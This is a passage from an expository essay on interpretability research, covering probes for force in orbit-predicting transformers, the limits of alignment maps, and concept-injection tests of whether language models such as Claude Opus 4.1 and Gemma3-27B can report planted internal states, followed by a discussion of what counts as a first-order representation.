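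Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the first-order variables. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighbouring places. A linear probe of the trained model recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that cannot reliably work out distances cannot calculate a force from them. The positions might have been stored in a form that a linear probe misses, but a poor representation of position could plausibly explain a poor representation of force.

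They then trained new models on simpler orbits, giving them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This solved the problem with positions, but whether the models represented force still depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Positions available to the model | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

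When the model can use 100 positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. When it can use only two, which are too few to fit an ellipse, it seems to calculate a force, as Newton would. So a model could represent position accurately without representing force accurately. The models that could use more positions also predicted more accurately, so better predictions were not evidence that a model represented the force better.

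This evidence comes from linear probes alone. Force depends only on position in these simulations, so a probe might succeed because the activity contains a rich description of position, whether or not the model uses force to predict the next point. Researchers could test this by changing the activity so that the probe's estimate of force increases, then checking whether the predicted path curves more sharply towards the sun. Until someone does this, we have good evidence that force is easy to read from the two-position model's activity, but not that the model uses force to make its predictions.

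### When the mapping does the work

Interventions also have a weakness. A variable may be spread over many numbers in a network, so researchers often train a second program, an *alignment map*, to find it. The map translates the network's activity into a form in which each variable has its own place, where researchers can swap a variable before translating the result back. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task.

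The most important assumption is that each layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart. A sufficiently complicated map can then assign to each network state the value the chosen algorithm would have for the input that produced it. When the researchers swap a value, the map can be defined to return a network state that produces the algorithm's new answer. The match is then perfect even if the algorithm is contained only in the map and not in the network.

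One of their tests used a task about relations between relations. A small network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. This closely resembles matching AA with BB and CD with EF. One possible algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm matched the network's early layers well and its third layer much less well, which seemed to show where the network kept the two results. With more powerful maps, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly. With these maps, it even matched networks with random connections, which had learned nothing, more than 80% of the time.

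The result was more extreme for language models completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is the other person mentioned earlier. With a powerful map, the match was 100% for untrained models. The two smallest models never learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with them.

A high intervention score is therefore not enough to show that a network compares two relations. The score has to come from a restricted map. Researchers usually restrict the map to a linear one, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled reason to think that networks always store information linearly. Researchers should also compare the score with that of an untrained network and test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, it failed on sentences with another set. A map that had found how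 the network represents sentence structure should have worked with any names.

This objection is much weaker against the experiments with the drinks and the word patterns. Prakash and colleagues obtained their main results by copying whole lists of numbers from one story to the same position in another, and Yang and colleagues copied the whole output of attention heads. Neither procedure needs a map that could work out the answer itself. A different algorithm might still predict the same effects, since a network, like an animal, can perform a function in more than one way. But each further intervention can rule out some alternatives, whereas repeating a behavioural test under the same conditions cannot.

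### Reports about planted states

Self-reports test the dependence most directly, because the higher-order representation would be about a state in the same network. If a model writes that it is thinking about bread, it may be reporting something in its own activity. But it has also learned from many texts in which people describe their thoughts, so it could write the sentence without being in any such state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by inserting the state into the model and then asking the model about it.

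Lindsey obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread, then subtracting its average activity when it was asked to talk about other words. Lindsey told the model that an experimenter might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A report counted only if the model correctly identified the concept and said yes before writing the word. If it had written the word first, it could have inferred the concept from its own output.

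Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected state on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. If its true false-alarm rate were above 3%, a run of 100 trials without a false alarm would happen less than 5% of the time. A report of an injected state is therefore probably at least six times as likely when there is one as when there is none. The lack of a report is poor evidence that nothing was injected, because the model fails to report about 80% of injections. This matches the direction of inference in Povinelli and Henley's rule, because a correct report is strong evidence for the state it is about, but the state's presence does not make a report likely.

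In some failures, an injected state influences what a model writes but not what it reports about itself in the same answer. For example, after Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", a model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey also found that the patterns did not increase the number of yeses to unrelated questions whose answer was normally no, which is evidence against a general bias toward saying yes. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the instructions allowed it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so its claims to detect a thought were not just a way to mention the concept. However, when Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

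A report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity before that answer, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The model was much like a blindsight patient whose experimenter gives her a made-up score, since it drew a reasonable conclusion from evidence that somebody else had supplied.

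*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends the experiment to models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. The results for Gemma3-27B depended heavily on how the model was trained.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
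| The same, with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported an injection far more often than it did afterward, but those reports were worthless as evidence because they were just as common without an injection. They may not have involved even a mistaken awareness of an internal state, which philosophers discuss as a higher-order thought without a target. In the last row, a report was nearly nine times as probable with an injection as without. The table's percentages count any report of an injection. The model both reported the injection and named the right concept on 4.6% of trials after training as an assistant, and on 24.1% once its tendency to refuse had been reduced.

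In a second family of models, OLMo, the ability first appeared when developers trained the models to prefer better answers to worse ones. It had not appeared when they trained the models only to imitate good answers. This counts against the idea that the models merely copied how people talk about their thoughts, because examples of such talk would have been in the data used earlier in training.

The study also traced how Gemma detects an injection. Some components, called gates, produce the answer "no" by default. Other components, the detectors, respond to unusual activity and suppress the gates, so that the model can answer "yes". Different injected concepts activate different detectors, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate components in later layers. When the researchers trained one small adjustment to the model, detection rose by 75 percentage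 points on concepts not used in the training, with no increase in false alarms. The detection rate without the adjustment therefore understates what the model can detect.

Because the researchers chose when to plant the state, these experiments show that the model's report depends on it, but not that the model has a thought *about* it. Lindsey requires a model to represent the fact that it has a certain thought before it says so, likens this to a higher-order thought, and acknowledges that the evidence for it is only indirect. The gates in Gemma come closest to the property that Lau and Brown attribute to the brain when it sets a threshold for its own signals. The gates respond to whether the model's activity is unusual, which is a fact about the model rather than the world. But a smoke alarm also responds to unusual conditions without having a thought about them, and a model that detects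 an injection with one mechanism and names it with another might never combine the two into anything like "I am thinking about bread".

### What a text-only model can detect directly

If "first-order" strictly covers only what a system can detect directly, the first-order representations of a model trained only on text are of words and the relations between them. The labels in the stories about drinks fit this reading well. "First drink" describes the order in which a story mentions the drinks, which a writer could change without changing what happened in the restaurant.

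On this strict reading, a bottle would be as unobservable to the model as Bob's belief about it, and almost everything the model represented about the world would count as higher-order. Most researchers would find that odd. They could instead define a first-order representation as one that is *about* objects and events, however the system learned of them. This is closer to Lau and Brown's usage, and it allows for cases such as one that Liu and colleagues mention. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe can recover a rough map of the world from a language model's activity, so that activity varies with where places are even though the model has never seen them.

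People born blind learn about sight in a similar way, but hearing and touch connect many of their other words to things they detect for themselves. A text-only model's words are connected to things only through the people who wrote its training data. Salay would deny that the model's states represent places at all. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe does not refute her, because it shows that the information is present but not what the model does with it.

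What we can infer from a model's success depends on what we mean by "first-order representations". The phrase may mean representations of what the text mentions, or representations that would let the model recognise people and objects in a photograph. Reading the story requires only the first kind. If interventions show that a model uses a variable for who can observe whom, they also give strong reason to think that it has registered which names and actions the story mentions. Neither the interventions nor success on a written test shows whether it has the second kind.
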